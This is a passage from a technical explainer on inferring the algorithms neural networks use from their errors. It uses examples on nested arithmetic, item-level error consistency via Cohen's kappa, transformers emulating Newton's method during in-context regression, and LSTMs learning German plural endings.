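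The revised stack explains why left-branching expressions are easy, but it doesn't by itself explain why right-branching ones are hard. In the right-branching case, a network that flipped its mode at every minus would still need the stack only after the last number. Right-branching expressions become hard if the network works out the mode from the stored minuses and can't store enough of them. If it could store only one, it would treat (a - (b - (c - d))) as a - b - c - d instead of a - b + c - d.

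Right-branching expressions that contain only plus signs would be a new test, because the limited recursive strategy still fails on them, while the revised strategy never needs its stack for them. With a one-item stack, for example, the limited recursive strategy evaluates (3 + (1 + (-2 + (4 + 3)))) as 5 instead of 9.

| Limited strategy | Left-branching, several minuses | Right-branching, several minuses | Right-branching, only pluses |
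|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, shallow stack | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Cumulative, shallow stack for every bracket | wrong | correct | correct |
| Cumulative, mode read from a shallow stack of minuses | correct | wrong | correct |
| Cumulative, fading total | small errors | larger errors | larger errors |

### Agreement on individual items

The average error for each type of expression doesn't show which particular expressions the network gets wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, a measure that compares two systems item by item. The paper applied it to people and image-recognition networks, but it can also compare a network with a simulated procedure.

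The researcher marks each answer as right or wrong and finds the share of items on which the two systems match, counting both shared successes and shared failures. Two accurate systems will match often by chance. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is:

expected = p × q + (1 - p) × (1 - q)

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the largest possible excess:

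κ = (observed - expected) / (1 - expected)

A κ of 0 means the systems agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. In an invented example, a network evaluates 200 expressions and gets 160 right, while two limited procedures, A and B, each get 150 right.

| Outcome | Network and A | Network and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 124 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 14 |
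| Only the network right | 20 | 36 |
| Only the procedure right | 10 | 26 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Expected agreement | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| κ | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The procedures are equally accurate, but the network shares 30 failures with A, compared with the 10 expected by chance. An unlimited procedure would be useless for this comparison because it makes no errors. Its observed and expected agreement with the network would both equal the network's accuracy, so κ would be 0.

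Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to images and found that standard networks agreed with one another more than people did. Agreement between networks and people was close to chance for line drawings and for images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. They conclude that people and these networks probably use very different strategies.

Difficulty can inflate κ because almost any limited procedure is more likely to fail on long expressions, so two unrelated procedures may fail on many of the same items. A researcher can reduce this problem by calculating κ separately for each combination of length and nesting. For numerical answers, the size and direction of each error also help identify the algorithm. In the left-branching example above, the shallow cumulative strategy would produce the wrong answer 9, so a network that answers 2 has not made that strategy's error.

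### Errors in learning from examples

Transformers that learn a linear rule from examples provide a larger test of this approach. Each input sequence contains pairs of a vector x and a number y, where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The weights in this sum differ between sequences, so the network must infer them from the pairs to predict y for a new x. It must do this without changing its own weights, which is called in-context learning.

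*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) compared trained transformers with textbook methods on problems with too few examples to determine the answer, so that different valid methods would give different predictions. It measured the squared difference between the predictions and compared the weights those predictions implied. With noiseless data and eight-dimensional inputs, the transformers agreed closely with ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples. The closest method changed with the network's depth and the amount of noise.

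This is better evidence of which function the network computes than of which steps it takes. Several methods, including gradient descent and iterative Newton's method, converge on the least-squares answer by repeatedly improving an estimate, but their intermediate estimates have different errors.

With one-dimensional inputs, for example, the main task is to divide by a number s. Newton's method keeps an estimate M of 1/s and updates it:

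new M = 2M - s × M²

If the relative error is e = 1 - s × M, the update turns it into e². Gradient descent multiplies the error by a constant factor instead. Starting from an error of 0.5, with a factor of 0.5 for gradient descent, the errors are:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.000015 |

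Gradient descent would need 15 steps to match four steps of Newton's method, and 31 to match five.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for these patterns in a 12-layer transformer trained on 20-dimensional inputs with up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from every layer, they retrained the output layer on each layer's hidden states. For each layer, they listed the errors after each successive example, then calculated the cosine similarity between this list and the matching list for each candidate method after k steps. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional.

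From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more iterations of Newton's method than the layer before it. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. In a harder test, half the directions in the input data had 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still matched the result of 21 iterations of Newton's method.

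A comparison with an LSTM shows why the pattern of errors matters as well as their average size. The LSTM's average error was similar to that of Newton's method after five iterations, but the LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, and Newton's method was not. Fu and colleagues conclude that the LSTM behaves more like a method that updates its estimate one example at a time.

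They claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method (one that uses the curvature of the error), not Newton's method specifically, because a related method called BFGS also advanced in step with the layers. They also cite a later result by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method and converge just as fast. So the errors can rule out ordinary gradient descent but not every variant of it.

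Fu and colleagues construct a transformer that carries out k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, and *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression. These proofs show that transformers can implement such methods, but not that training finds these solutions. The network Fu and colleagues construct performs one iteration per layer, while the trained layers advanced by about three, so the construction isn't a literal description of the trained network. The layer-by-layer errors also depend on the retrained output layers, which are decoders, so this evidence isn't fully independent of decoding.

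### German plurals

In *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021) combined behavioural analysis, decoding and intervention on one task. They trained LSTMs to write a noun's plural after reading its grammatical gender and then its letters. Most German plurals add -(e)n, -e, -er, -s or nothing. The networks chose the right ending for 92.3% of new nouns. During training, they often gave nouns from the rare -er and -s classes the endings of more common classes.

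The researchers used behavioural tests to find out which cues the networks used to choose plural endings. When they relabelled nouns as feminine, most predictions changed to -(e)n. Nouns that take -s average 8 letters, compared with about 11 overall. To test whether the networks relied on length, the researchers lengthened nouns by adding another noun, such as "Haupt", to the front. The last part of a German compound generally determines its plural, so the correct ending stayed the same, but the networks chose -s less often for the longer words.

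Next, the researchers trained decoders to predict the ending each network would choose. They used the F1 score to compare the decoders with simple rules based on gender and final letters. This score is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and makes few false identifications. The decoders could recognise -(e)n as soon as the network had read the gender. For the other endings, the decoders improved as the network read more letters. Once the network had read the whole word, they matched the best rules for -(e)n, -e and no ending, but scored lower than the best rules for -er and -s.

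The researchers intervened on nouns that a network had given the wrong ending, shifting the network's hidden state in the direction that made the decoder favour the right ending.

| Correct ending | Wrong predictions that the intervention corrected |
|---|---|
| -(e)n | 43% |
| -er | 25% |
| -e | 21% |
| none | 18% |
| -s | 8.7% |

The interventions rarely produced a different wrong ending, although they sometimes garbled the rest of the word. Most wrong predictions didn't change at all.

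All three methods give consistent results for -(e)n. The networks associate it with feminine gender, a decoder can detect it once they have read the gender, and moving the state towards it often changes the answer. For -s, decoding and intervention both gave weak results, and changing the length of the words gave the clearest evidence of how the networks chose. A rule-based model from Belth and colleagues (2021), which chose the right ending for 89.0% of new nouns, also uses gender and final letters as its features. But the networks could use the same features without applying the rules in the same order or making the same exceptions. Calculating κ over individual nouns would compare the networks with the model more directly.

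### Different algorithms with the same errors

The main objection to inferring an algorithm from errors is that different algorithms can make the same errors. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always return the same result. They therefore treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

One reply is to limit the computation. If we stop both sorting methods early, Quicksort leaves a list divided into smaller and larger items, while Mergesort leaves short sorted stretches. A researcher can similarly limit a trained network by adding noise to its hidden state or giving it inputs longer than those used in training. This works only if the researcher knows how the limit would affect each procedure. In the arithmetic example, a cumulative strategy may do worse on left-branching or right-branching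 expressions depending on whether its stack or its running total fails.

Two networks could also run the same procedure without making similar errors. If their random noise is independent, they could fail on different items, which would bring κ close to 0. Before treating a low κ as evidence against a procedure, a researcher should check that the network's errors are repeatable, for example by comparing several networks trained in the same way or by adding fresh noise to the same network.

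Procedures that produce the same error pattern can still use different intermediate variables. A recursive network with a shallow stack and a cumulative network with a running total that fades would both do worse on right-branching expressions. But in the middle of such an expression, the recursive network's state should contain the value of the current bracket, while the cumulative network's state should contain a slightly reduced running total. Comparing decoders for these two variables on right-branching expressions could therefore show which procedure a network uses when its errors are consistent with both.
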